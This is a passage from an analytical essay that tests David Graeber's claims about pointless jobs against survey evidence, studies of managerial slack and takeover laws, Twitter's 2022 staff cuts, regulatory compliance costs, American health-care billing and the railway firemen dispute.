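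Whatever the cause of the feeling, workers who think their work is useless tend to be less happy. Soffia and colleagues used a World Health Organization wellbeing index, which combines five statements about mood, calm, energy, sleep and interest in daily life. British workers who felt their work was useless scored 49.3 on average, compared with 64.5 for those who felt it was useful, and the gap across the EU was similar. Low mood might also lead people to underrate their work, so the job may not cause the whole gap. In Dur and van Lent's data, the drop in job satisfaction associated with a useless job was about half as large among workers who said they didn't mind whether their job was useful, but half of those in useless jobs did mind.

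### From 37 per cent to more than half

Graeber's claim that more than half of all work is pointless starts from the 37 per cent who told YouGov that their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world, and adds to it in three ways. The simplest is to include the 13 per cent who were unsure, which makes 50 per cent who are not sure that their job makes a meaningful contribution. That is accurate, but being unsure whether a job contributes to the world is very different from being unable to justify its existence.

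Graeber also counts wasted time in useful jobs. He argues that if 37 to 40 per cent of jobs are pointless, and at least half of the work in the remaining office jobs is too, then at least half of all work could be eliminated. This adds up if useful office jobs make up about a quarter of all jobs. But his evidence on wasted time is a survey of how office workers spend their days, and he counted email and administrative tasks as waste along with needless meetings and interruptions. Soffia and colleagues object that nobody had asked the workers whether those tasks were pointless. Some email is, but writing to suppliers is part of a purchasing clerk's job.

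The third addition is the useful work that supports pointless jobs, such as cleaning the offices of a company that does nothing of value. Graeber supposes that 37 per cent of the remaining 63 per cent of jobs do such work, and concludes that slightly over half of all labour is pointless in the broad sense. His own numbers add up to 60 per cent, since 37 per cent of 63 is about 23. He has no evidence for the second 37 per cent, and assumes that pointless jobs need support in proportion to their number.

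Soffia and colleagues think Graeber counts workers in supporting jobs twice, because any who thought their jobs pointless would already be in the original 37 per cent. He could reply that the cleaner doesn't know the company upstairs is useless, so she would have called her job useful. This is a reasonable point about cleaners, but he can't make it and also hold that workers are the best judges of their own jobs.

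The total depends mostly on the starting figure. Under the same generous assumption about supporting jobs, Dur and van Lent's 8 per cent gives a total of about 15 per cent, the European survey's 4.8 per cent gives about 9 per cent, and Walo's 19 per cent gives about 34 per cent. Only the YouGov figure gives a total above half.

### What a worker's answer can't show

These surveys can't show whether a salary is a transfer, because their questions covered the work's value to society or the world but not its value to the employer. An employer can lose money on a job that does everyone else a great deal of good.

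The surveys also don't measure how much value a job produces. The coordinator with the 90,000-dollar salary could honestly say that her reports were useful, since they saved the company some money, and a survey would count her job as useful even though two-thirds of her salary was a transfer. Jobs like hers, which produce something but much less than they cost, could be far more common than jobs that produce nothing, and the surveys would miss nearly all of them.

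Overstaffing is just as hard to see. If ten clerks process insurance claims that eight could easily handle, all ten can truthfully say that they do useful work, but the company would lose nothing if two of them left. The pay of two clerks is therefore a transfer, even though no particular clerk has a useless job. Workers usually know what they do all day, but they may not know whether their employer needs them, because that depends on what would happen if they weren't there.

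The error can also go the other way, as with the bank technician who wrongly thinks her tests are pointless. People may also not want to admit to a stranger, or to themselves, that their work is worthless. Eurofound interviews people at home or in a neutral place, never at work, which removes the fear that a manager might overhear but probably not the wish to seem useful.

Dur and van Lent acknowledge that they can't say how much labour is wasted, because objective measures of a job's usefulness are hard to find and may not exist. That is a fair point about social value, but a job's value to the employer is easier to study, at least in principle, because posts sometimes fall vacant or disappear. If a company leaves a post empty for a year and its costs, sales and delays stay the same, that is better evidence that the salary was a transfer than the worker's own account of the job.

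## Why companies might pay for work they do not need

Economists have good reason to doubt that companies often pay people to fill posts that could sit empty for a year without harm. A company that employs idle staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so the rival can charge less and take its customers. Graeber agrees that firms with unnecessary workers are unlikely to survive in very competitive markets. He thinks this reasoning is why libertarians and orthodox Marxists both insist that pointless jobs must be an illusion.

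The objection is weaker for firms with more profit to waste. Imagine two companies that each sell 300 million dollars' worth of goods a year and employ 50 people they do not need at 90,000 dollars apiece, or 4.5 million dollars in total. The first faces little competition, and an efficient firm of its size in that industry makes a profit of 30 million. The company makes 25.5 million instead and carries on comfortably. In the second company's industry, an efficient firm makes only 3 million, so the company loses 1.5 million a year and must cut the jobs or close.

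Weak competition is not enough to protect the 50 jobs, though, because the first company's owners still lose 4.5 million dollars a year. If investors value such companies at fifteen times their annual profit, somebody could buy the company, dismiss the 50 people and raise its value by 67.5 million dollars. A reviewer for the magazine Commonweal raised this objection to Graeber's theory, asking why shareholders don't demand the money for themselves even if large firms face little competition. Any account of unneeded jobs in companies has to explain why owners don't act as well as why customers don't leave.

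### Managerial feudalism

Graeber argues that many large companies no longer work like those in textbooks, which profit by making something for less than customers will pay, so that each unnecessary worker reduces the profit. He says big companies, above all in finance, increasingly live by taking a share of money that other people have earned, through fees, interest and legal claims. He notes that in 2006 JPMorgan Chase reported making about two-thirds of its profits from fees and penalties. In his account, the people at the top then share this income among followers, as his feudal lord did with spare grain, and use the jobs to reward allies and buy off possible troublemakers.

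Followers want followers of their own. In feudal Europe, a king gave land to a baron, who gave parts of it to his own vassals, and so on down to the lord of the manor. Graeber thinks any organisation that mainly distributes wealth, instead of making things, will develop ranks in the same way. The Sapiens article *Revisiting the Spiritual Violence of BS Jobs* adds that managers have a more ordinary incentive, because their status, and often their pay, depends on how many people work under them.

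Graeber's argument is weakest where it moves from firms earning money through fees to firms hiring unneeded staff. An unneeded assistant's salary reduces shareholders' profits whether the firm is a bank collecting penalties or a factory selling cars. A lack of competition lets a firm keep the assistant, and banks can lack competition without being feudal. The Commonweal reviewer noticed that Graeber's theory depends on rising market concentration, though Graeber never says so, and added that premise to the argument.

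Graeber's best evidence for deliberate waste is a case where inefficiency earned money. British banks had sold customers unwanted insurance policies, and the courts ordered them to return much of the money. Elliot worked for an accountancy firm that a bank had hired to handle the claims. He said the firm deliberately trained its staff badly and kept changing its procedures, so that they got cases wrong and had to redo them. He believed this helped the firm extend its contract. If Elliot was right, the accountancy firm profited from its staff's work, while the bank, or whoever backed it, paid for work it did not need. Nobody there meant to support Elliot.

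Graeber's witnesses from the banks disagree about overstaffing. Simon, who analysed risks for several large international banks, estimated that one of them did not need 80 per cent of its 60,000 staff. He once wrote a program that did the work of 25 people for 5 per cent of what they cost, but the executive they reported to was hostile and the bank never used it. If the program worked as well as Simon said, about 95 per cent of those salaries was a transfer, since the bank could have had the same output for the other 5 per cent. But his estimate for the rest of the staff was a guess. Rupert, who worked at a bank in London, thought the whole industry added no value but called it lean, with few people who literally did nothing. The exceptions he gave were mostly in human resources and middle management. One approval system listed 25 middle managers, any of whom could have approved his request,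 and he had heard of only one.

Graeber's favourite example has a similar problem. Workers at the Elephant Tea factory near Marseille had improved its machines, speeding up production by more than 50 per cent. Unilever, the owner, did not raise their pay or expand the plant. According to a worker who showed Graeber round, it increased the number of managers from two to about seven, and they wandered about looking for something to do until one suggested closing the factory and moving production to Poland. The workers were occupying the factory when Graeber heard the story, so they were not neutral. And if production in Poland was cheaper, the suggestion was very valuable to Unilever's shareholders, at the expense of everybody at the factory. That would make the managers' jobs look more like zero-sum work than sinecures.

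Graeber has better data on universities. Between 1975 and 2005, the number of administrators and managers rose by 66 per cent at public colleges in the United States and by 135 per cent at private ones. He reasons that politicians press public colleges to save money, whereas a private college answers only to its trustees, who are usually rich and think it normal for an important person to have a large staff. The comparison does not adjust for how much each kind of college grew. Most of these colleges also have no shareholders, so the comparison supports the idea that managers hire freely when nobody owns the money they spend, but it does not show that they can do so in a company.

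If managerial feudalism does create jobs, it supports workers only as a side effect of executives hiring subordinates to gain status. Executives would choose people who make them look important, and would have no reason to favour those who need the income.

### Parkinson's law

Subordinates can also make an office busy without making it useful. The classic account is *Parkinson's Law* (1955), a satirical article for The Economist by the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson. It begins with the remark that work expands to fill the time available for it. It then argues that the number of officials grows whether or not there is more work, because officials want subordinates rather than rivals and because they make work for each other.

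An official, A, feels overworked. He could resign, but he would lose his pension. He could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then compete with him for promotion. So he asks for two assistants, C and D, because a single assistant would become almost his equal, while each of two will fear the other's promotion. When C complains of overwork, C gets two assistants, and D must have two as well. Seven people now do what A used to do alone. They send drafts to one another, amend them and deal with one another's leave and quarrels. A works later than ever and corrects the final version back to what he would have written by himself.

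This explains how people can be exhausted by work that nobody needs, which Gerte's example does not. Oscar, a Hollywood scriptwriter, told Graeber about something similar. Scripts passed through half a dozen executives, each of whom asked for changes to justify their presence. None wanted to approve a script in case the film failed, or reject it in case somebody else made it and it succeeded.

Parkinson's evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy:

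| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

He expected people to reply that ships had become more complicated. He said this might explain the increase in technical staff in the dockyards, but the number of officials in London had grown twice as fast. He also pointed to the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 1,139 in 1947 to 1,661 in 1954 while its colonies were becoming independent.

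The trend at the Admiralty was real, but Parkinson's figures probably exaggerate it. Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*, which records the official figures ministers gave Parliament at the time, puts the headquarters staff at 2,072 in August 1914 and 3,195 in October 1927, a rise of 54 per cent, while the total serving under the Admiralty fell by 20 per cent. When an MP made a similar comparison in Hansard (1968), a defence minister still argued that modern ships and weapons were far more complex and that most of the Navy's civilian staff worked on them. The number of ships is a poor measure of how much work a navy needs, but it is hard to believe that the work rose by half between 1914 and 1927.

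The number of officials does not inevitably grow. R. A. Butler, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied to Parkinson's article within weeks, telling Parliament that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by about 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955). Officials multiply until someone with power over the budget objects, and in a company the owners should be the ones to do so.

A company can also need its managers more than its other staff think. *Bullshit Jobs and Parkinson's Law* describes Project Oxygen, a 2009 internal Google study whose engineers expected to confirm that management was overhead. They found that the teams with the best managers performed significantly better. When Google tried removing layers of management, engineers asked for their managers back. The study compared good managers with bad ones, so it can't show whether Google had the right number, but it weakens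 the assumption that a manager who writes no code produces nothing.

In Parkinson's example, official A adds C to H to the payroll to get a promotion, not to support them. Parkinson did see that the extra jobs might keep people employed, and he ended with a joke about it. He wrote that people who thought such growth was essential to full employment were entitled to their opinion, and so were those who doubted the stability of an economy based on "reading each other's minutes".

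### Empires and quiet lives

Economists point out that the people who run large companies rarely own much of them. In one sample of large American companies, 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of their company's shares. An executive with 1 per cent of the shares who spends a million dollars of the company's money on something he enjoys loses only 10,000 dollars himself, and the other shareholders pay the rest. Unless they watch him closely, he may well think it worth the price.

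In some theories, managers are empire builders who want a bigger company, with more plants and staff, even where growth is unprofitable. In others, they want a quiet life and will spend money to avoid closing plants, arguing with unions or dismissing people they know. Both motives can leave a company with unneeded jobs, but only empire building gives managers a reason to seek new staff.

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested these theories using a change in American law. In the 1980s an outsider could buy a badly run company against its managers' wishes, often with borrowed money, and sell parts of it to repay the loans. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that made this harder. A buyer whose shareholding passed a certain level had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand.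 This gave managers less to fear from a takeover and more freedom to do what they liked.

The laws applied to companies according to where they were legally incorporated, wherever their plants happened to be. This allowed a neat comparison. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a plant in New York that belonged to a Delaware company gained protection, while a plant down the road that belonged to a California company did not. Both faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan followed American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995 and compared changes in the protected ones with changes in the others:

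- **Wages.** Production workers' pay rose by about 1 per cent. In head offices and similar establishments, pay rose by about 4 per cent.
- **Office staff.** The number of employees in these offices rose by roughly 8 to 11 per cent.
- **Plants.** In a typical year a company closed or sold about 9 per cent of its plants and built or bought about 6.5 per cent. Both rates fell by about two percentage points, so companies did not grow overall.
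- **Results.** Protected plants slipped by more than one place in a hundred when ranked by productivity within their industry, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life, because the managers they studied avoided opening plants as much as closing them, whereas an empire builder would have opened plants. The exception was offices, which grew, and they called this growth the only active empire building they found. Together, the rises in pay and staff numbers imply that the wage bill of an average office went up by 12 to 17 per cent.

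This is about the best evidence from companies for the hidden-welfare claim. When shareholders lost some of their control, money moved to employees, and white-collar employees got most of the benefit. The fall in productivity was largest two years or more after a law passed. Defenders of protection had suggested that secure workers would invest in skills useful to their employer, which would have let the money pay for itself, but there was no sign of such a delayed gain.

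The office results rest on weaker data than the other results. They come from a census that the government took only four times in the period, and Bertrand and Mullainathan did not know where the offices were, so they could not make the New York comparison. They also could not observe the age or education of the staff. Some of the extra pay may have gone to better-qualified people, and some of the extra staff may have been useful.

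Competition seems to matter, as the original objection predicts. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same laws and found that wages and overhead costs rose, and performance fell, only in industries with little competition. Li (2011) studied takeovers and found that buyers cut wages and employment in the plants they acquired while output stayed level with comparable plants, which suggests that some of the workers had not been necessary. However, buyers choose their targets, so these plants may not be typical, and because they were factories, the finding may not apply to office work.

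### How well the takeover evidence has held up

Later researchers have attacked the whole approach, and lawyers made the first objection. Catan and Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, argue that the finance researchers ignored the defences companies already had. The strongest is the poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the hostile bidder rights to new shares, shrinking the bidder's stake and making the takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware's highest court approved it in 1985, and a board can usually adopt one in a day. If managers could already stop a bidder that quickly, the new laws added very little protection, and it is hard to see how they could have changed wages.

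The "before" period is also a problem, because 38 states had an earlier set of takeover laws until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1982 (Karpoff and Wittry 2013, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*). Bertrand and Mullainathan's data begin in 1976, so many companies counted as unprotected in the early years were strongly protected. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these earlier laws, and for other laws and court decisions, the effect of the later laws on four of seven company measures was no longer statistically significant.

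Overhead costs, which include most office salaries, were one of the three measures that survived. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) reproduced the later published version of these results, in which the laws raised overhead by 1.8 per cent of a company's assets without the extra legal controls and 1.1 per cent with them.

Baker then checked the timing of the changes. If a law raises overhead, companies with and without the law should follow similar paths until it passes and diverge afterwards. The timing often did not fit, even in the same data. Older statistical methods can give misleading results when states adopt a law in different years, so he also used newer ones and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect. Many researchers have looked for effects of the same few laws, and Baker cites a warning by Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues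 (2023), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, that some of them will find effects by chance.

None of this directly refutes the 2003 result. Baker tested figures from company accounts, not the census data on head-office pay and staff numbers, and Karpoff and Wittry argue that the laws did give managers some extra protection, because using a poison pill has drawbacks for them. But the head-office results already had the weakest data, and I would not put much weight on a 4 per cent rise that nobody has reproduced with better methods. The theory is still plausible and has some support, mainly in industries with little competition.

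Managers' preference for a quiet life is the mechanism that comes closest to deliberate support. A manager who keeps an unneeded employee because he can't face dismissing her protects her income, even if he does it for his own peace of mind. Alphonso, by contrast, made his translators look busy for their sake. But such protection depends on a manager's feelings and on other people's money, and it favours the staff he meets every day.

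### Labour hoarding

Keeping idle workers through a slump, known as labour hoarding, can be cheaper than dismissing them, because hiring replacements when orders return is expensive.

Suppose an analyst earns 7,500 dollars a month and has no work. Dismissing her would cost 15,000 dollars in severance pay, and replacing her later would cost another 15,000 in recruitment. Her successor would also produce 22,500 dollars less than she would have during the first few months of learning the job. Keeping her therefore avoids 52,500 dollars in costs, which is seven months' salary. If the company expects the slump to last five months, it should keep her. If it expects a slump of a year, it should let her go unless she can do enough useful work in the meantime. If she did odd jobs worth 2,500 dollars a month, the company could keep her for up to ten and a half months without losing money compared with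 dismissing her.

A well-paid analyst with nothing to do in month three might well say in a survey that her job was useless. But her salary is not a transfer, because it buys the company her work in the following year. Someone who observes a company only once can easily mistake such a salary for a transfer, so the value of a job needs to be measured over a whole business cycle.

Hoarding becomes an unintended transfer when the employer misjudges how long a slump will last. If the slump lasts two years and the company keeps hoping for a recovery, it will have paid the analyst 180,000 dollars for no work, to avoid a cost of 52,500. Hoarding also can't explain a permanent stock of pointless jobs, since it should grow in recessions and shrink in booms. Dur and van Lent found a small rise in useless jobs in weak economies, which fits this pattern.

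### Twitter after October 2022

Companies rarely test how many staff they need, because finding out is risky and unpleasant. Twitter came close to doing so when Elon Musk bought it for 44 billion dollars on 27 October 2022. Musk had made an unsolicited offer that April. The board adopted a poison pill the next day, then agreed to sell ten days after that. A pill gives managers time and bargaining power, but it doesn't oblige them to use either.

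Twitter had more than 7,500 full-time employees at the end of 2021. Musk dismissed about half the staff in early November 2022, and later that month told the rest to commit to long, intense hours or leave. Many left. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a drop of roughly 80 per cent.

The service became less reliable, though it did not collapse as some former employees had predicted. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. In March a small technical change stopped links from working across the site, and Musk complained that the code was extremely brittle.

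The decline in safety work was more visible. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published figures it had obtained from the company, by then called X. Between the takeover and May 2023, the number of trust and safety engineers fell from 279 to 55, and the number of moderators the company employed directly fell from 107 to 51. The number of contractors, who did most of the moderation, fell only from 2,613 to 2,305. The typical response time to reports of hateful conduct rose by 20 per cent for public posts and 75 per cent for private messages.

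Revenue had been about 5.1 billion dollars in 2021. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was still losing cash, partly because of the heavy debt from the purchase. The business survived, but according to press reports of figures that investors saw, its revenue in 2024 was about 2.7 billion dollars, about half the 2021 level, with a profit of about 1.25 billion before interest, tax and some other costs.

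Twitter kept its site running for years without 80 per cent of its staff, which many engineers would not have believed possible. This does not show that all of those workers had bullshit jobs, because keeping the site running was only part of what the staff did. Some sold advertising, and some kept the site fit for advertisers to appear on, so at least part of the revenue Twitter lost may have been their private value to the company. It is impossible to say how much, because Musk changed nearly everything else as well. He loosened the moderation rules, let banned accounts back, sold verification badges and quarrelled with advertisers in public.

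An overall figure also hides differences between the jobs. Some of the people who left were probably like the bank technician, whose tests prevent failures that would otherwise happen much later. Others may have been like Parkinson's officials. A few months of normal service isn't enough to tell the two groups apart, but the extra outages suggest that the company lost at least some people like the technician.

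Even the jobs that turned out to be unnecessary were not obviously a gift. In early 2021 Twitter's managers promised investors at least 7.5 billion dollars in revenue in 2023, and during 2021 they increased the number of employees by more than a third, from about 5,500. They hired most of the new people to deliver growth that never came, so the salaries were a transfer made by mistake, which ended when Musk took over.

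## Work created by rules and by rivalry between firms

A company can also have good reason to hire people for work that the public does not need. A law may require a report, and the fine for not filing it may exceed the salary of the person who writes it. Or a rival may have hired an expensive law firm, which makes it risky to go to court with a cheap one. The employer would lose money without these workers, so competition and watchful owners will not remove their jobs, even though the jobs' value to society may be much lower than their value to the employer, or even negative.

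### How much work rules create

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured how much American firms pay their own staff to comply with government rules. They worked out what share of each occupation's tasks serves regulation, then applied that share to what each workplace spent on the occupation. Nearly all of a compliance officer's pay might count, but only part of an accountant's. Between 2002 and 2014 the average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a regulatory task. The total was up to 239 billion dollars in 2014, enough to pay about 2.7 million people 90,000 dollars each, though many more people than that share the work.

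The burden has grown slowly. A chart in *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows it rising about 7 per cent on the strict definition and 8 per cent on the loose one over those twelve years. The figures leave out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants, but outside advisers make up only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, according to industry surveys cited in the summary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

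Even if all of this work were worthless, it would account for only about one dollar in thirty of pay, far too little to explain the 37 per cent of British workers who told YouGov that their jobs made no meaningful contribution. It could explain a good part of the 5 to 10 per cent who seem to have useless jobs in roughly Graeber's sense, but only if most of the rules achieve nothing. The study measured the cost of compliance but not its benefits.

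In the later journal version, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share of wages spent on compliance is highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47 per cent greater than in the smallest firms. A very large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs its medium-sized rivals more. One banker told Graeber that the biggest banks lobbied for rules that suited them, then expected everybody to pretend that the government had imposed them.

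### The state or the corporation

In *Beyond David Graeber* (Economic Affairs, 2025), Sémanne blames the state for most pointless jobs. He defines a bullshit job as one that usually would not survive without regulation, subsidy or legal privilege. He argues that rules turn productive effort into paperwork, and that subsidies let organisations keep posts that produce nothing because their funding is guaranteed. He adds that quotas and reporting duties reward the appearance of good conduct, and that cheap credit draws graduates into finance and compliance. His summary for Mises Wire, *When Regulation, Not Capitalism, Creates Fake Jobs*, repeats Graeber's example of a Spanish civil servant who drew a salary for six years without turning up. Sémanne thinks this could happen only because nobody's profit depended on him.

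If Sémanne is right, pointless jobs should be most common where governments spend and regulate most. He contrasts France, where the state spends more than 57 per cent of national income, with Switzerland and Singapore, but three countries are a weak test. Dur and van Lent's survey suggests that the public sector is not the main source of pointless jobs, since workers in business were much more likely than public employees to think their jobs useless. Sémanne could reply that civil servants may not notice that their work is useless, or that regulation creates the useless jobs in business.

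A bigger problem with Sémanne's definition is that it treats voluntary payment as proof of value. Under this definition, a meat inspector's job is suspect because it depends on regulation, and a state school teacher's because it depends on public money, but a telemarketer's job is not, as long as somebody pays for it freely. Voluntary payment is good evidence of value to the buyer and the seller, but not to the people the telemarketer interrupts.

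Graeber agrees that whole industries, such as corporate compliance, would not exist without government rules, but he denies that rules are the main cause of pointless jobs. He calls the market enthusiasts' argument circular, because every real market has some regulation that they can blame for whatever goes wrong. His evidence is that the number of administrators grew about twice as fast at private American colleges as at public ones, which he thinks rules could not explain. *Why Do So Many Modern Jobs Seem Pointless?*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that he is too dismissive of the case against regulation. The college figures suggest that something besides regulation contributed, but they cannot show how much of the growth at either kind of college came from regulation, because private colleges must follow many of the same federal rules as public ones.

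### Paying for American health care

American health insurance is the largest example that both sides could cite. Private insurers, the federal Medicare programme for older people and the Medicaid programme for poorer people all pay hospitals and doctors, at different prices. For hospital care that costs Medicare 1 dollar, private insurers pay about 2.45 dollars and Medicaid about 89 cents. Hospitals therefore need staff who know what to charge each payer and how to get claims paid, and insurers need staff to check the claims. Each side's staff are worth their pay largely because the other side has staff too. A hospital that dismissed its billing department would soon run out of money, and an insurer that paid every claim without checking it would receive many more claims.

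One way to estimate the cost is to imagine a single-payer system, in which one public insurer pays for nearly everyone's care. Bruenig (2026) did this in *Core Medicare for All*, written for the People's Policy Project, a think tank that favours the change. He kept total payments for care the same and counted only administrative savings. He estimates that in 2028 hospitals and doctors would save 205 billion dollars on billing and administration, and that replacing the insurers' overhead would save another 340 billion. Covering the 33 million people who would otherwise be uninsured would cost 27 billion, leaving a net saving of about 519 billion dollars, or 7.8 per cent of all American health spending.

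Not all of that money pays for office work, because insurers' overhead includes profits. Bruenig also assumes that people who already have insurance would use the same amount of care. But insurers' staff spend part of their time refusing to pay for treatment, and if nobody refused, patients would probably get more of it, some useful and some not. So part of what looks like waste in his estimate may hold down spending, though this seems unlikely to account for most of the 519 billion dollars.

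### What Obama said

Graeber's evidence that politicians protect this work is Barack Obama's remark about the jobs that a single-payer health system would end. Graeber wrongly presents it as the "then US president" reflecting on his main legislative achievement. Obama made the remark as a first-term senator in 2006, more than two years before he became president and about four years before his health law passed. He was speaking to the journalist David Sirota, who published the interview in The Nation (*Mr. Obama Goes To Washington*, reprinted by CBS News).

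The context also changes the meaning somewhat. Obama said he was willing to debate single-payer but was not convinced it was the best way to cover everyone. He then asked where the people who did the paperwork would find other jobs, and soon afterwards called himself agnostic about which model to use. He preferred to work through existing institutions where possible, because he thought this would be "less disruptive and less costly and less painful".

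Obama counted the loss of these incomes as a reason for caution, which is close to the reasoning behind the hidden-welfare claim, but he never said that the work was useless or that he wanted to keep it for its own sake. As president, he similarly told an audience in Portsmouth that moving to single-payer would be "too disruptive", in remarks that PolitiFact checked. Neither statement shows how much the jobs mattered when Congress wrote the law. After the 2026 elections, according to Bruenig, Obama called his own reform "jerry rigged" and encouraged House Democrats to go further.

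Obama's figure of one to three million jobs was rough. Dissident Voice's *President Obama* (2009), a polemic against him, cites a study by a nurses' union that supported single-payer. The union estimated that insurance companies would lose 440,000 jobs, but it expected a net gain of 2.6 million jobs, mostly because more people would get care. The two figures for lost jobs may not conflict, because Obama had also mentioned "other places", which could include hospital billing offices.

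### The railway firemen

American railways had faced Obama's question decades earlier, with manual workers. A fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 the railways and the unions signed a national agreement to employ firemen on them. Managers called this featherbedding, meaning work rules that require more staff than a job needs. According to Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, the railways put the total waste at more than 500 million dollars a year when they proposed to change their rules in 1959.

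The firemen kept a lookout from the left-hand side of the cab, passed signals to the engineer and dealt with mechanical faults. President Kennedy appointed Emergency Board No. 154 to prevent a national strike, and its 1963 report to him notes that the railways accepted that most of this work was necessary but argued only that the rest of the crew could do it. The unions implied that some firemen's jobs could go. An earlier presidential commission spent 13 months studying the railways' work rules and found that freight and yard trains rarely needed a fireman for safety, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969).

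The 1963 board proposed letting railways leave firemen's posts unfilled when they fell vacant, unless a union could show that this would endanger safety or overburden the crew. Firemen with ten years' service would keep their right to the work, with the option of retraining or early retirement. Most of those with less would keep it until the railway offered them a comparable job. The board said that railways and society had both gained from the new technology, so both should share generously in the cost to the workers.

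Negotiations failed, and Congress imposed arbitration. The arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", Time magazine reported. They ended 90 per cent of the jobs, but according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), only 3,500 of the industry's 40,000 firemen faced dismissal. Most of the others could stay until they died, retired, quit or received a comparable offer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, another presidential panel was still recommending in 1985 that about 5,000 firemen's jobs be eliminated as people left. The union replied that railways needed firemen because engineers came from their ranks.

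A similar settlement would partly answer Obama's concern. If a single-payer system put three million people out of work, his highest figure, and the government paid each of them $90,000 for a year, the total would be $270 billion. That is about half of what Bruenig thinks the system would save in 2028 alone.

### Work that cancels out

Two firms can also create work for each other without any rule. Imagine two drinks companies, each with a profit of 20 million dollars a year. A marketing team costs 3 million and takes 5 million in profit from the other company, unless the other company has a team too, in which case their efforts cancel out. One company's profit, in millions of dollars, would be:

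| | Rival has no team | Rival has a team |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no team | 20 | 15 |
| Company has a team | 22 | 17 |

Each company earns 2 million dollars more with a team than without one, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hire teams, and each ends up with 17 million instead of the 20 million it would have if neither hired. Each team earns its employer more than it costs, so no sensible owner would dismiss it. If the two companies could agree not to have teams, they would gain 6 million dollars between them, and both teams would be out of work.

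Rivalry can also create work for lawyers and traders. Graeber's "goons" include the top law firm that a company needs because its opponent has one. Some investment funds hold the whole market, while others pay analysts and traders to pick shares that will beat it. Together, the funds that pick shares own roughly the same mix as the market, so one can beat the average only if another falls short, and as a group they earn the market's return minus their fees.

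### Gains and losses to others, by profession

In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2015), Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl collected estimates of how much each profession adds to or takes from everyone else's income and wellbeing. They expressed these estimates as a share of total income in the United States in 2005, about 6.3 trillion dollars. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the profession's own earnings.

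| Profession | Share of all income | Effect on others, as share of all income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +9.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +2.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +0.15 |
| Sales | 3.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Management | 12.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −0.10 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −0.33 |

On this estimate, other people lose 33 cents for each dollar someone in finance earns, whereas they would lose the full dollar if the work were purely zero-sum. So even in finance, about two-thirds of the pay corresponds to something the work produces. If the coordinator with the 90,000-dollar salary had worked in finance at that wage, her social value would be about 60,000 dollars, the same as in the job she could have had elsewhere. Society would lose much more if she could have been a good teacher or scientist.

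These numbers are much less solid than they look. Lockwood and colleagues call them highly uncertain, and the sources are very different from one another:

- **Finance.** They used an estimate of what investors spend trying to beat the market, and treated all of it as a loss.
- **Law and engineering.** They used a comparison of economic growth across countries with more or fewer students in each subject. Countries differ in many other ways, so the small loss from law could easily be zero or a gain.
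- **Research.** They used the value people place on the longer lives that medical research has made possible. A narrower estimate, based on universities' benefits to nearby firms, is 2.7 per cent instead of 16.7.
- **Sales.** They found no overall estimate and assumed zero, because economic theory allows advertising to do good or harm.

Management matters most for the white-collar argument. Lockwood and colleagues assume that managers have no effect on other people's income, because one group of economists believes that chief executives' pay reflects their skill. Another group believes that much of this pay comes at shareholders' expense. On that view, managers would cost everybody else 7.7 per cent of all income, or about 485 billion dollars, which is more than five times the loss from finance. Clerks and most other office staff do not appear in the table. They are among the 82 per cent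 of workers whom the paper groups together and assumes to have no effect.

### What rules and rivalry buy

Defenders of this work say its critics overlook benefits such as the safety and trust that rules create. Suppose the law requires a food company to check and record the temperature of its cold stores. The company pays someone 90,000 dollars a year to do this, and the checks prevent illness that would cost customers 200,000 dollars. The company might never hire him without the law, but his work is worth more to society than his wage. The care-home employee Betsy also produced paperwork, but her forms about residents' leisure went into a computer and stayed there, benefiting nobody. An employer can have equally good reasons to pay for both jobs, so the fact that a rule created a job is no evidence against its value.

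Rules can also prevent expensive work later. The accountancy staff who slowly processed refunds for British banks' customers had that work only because the banks had sold people insurance they did not want. Employing a few compliance officers with the power to stop those sales would have cost much less.

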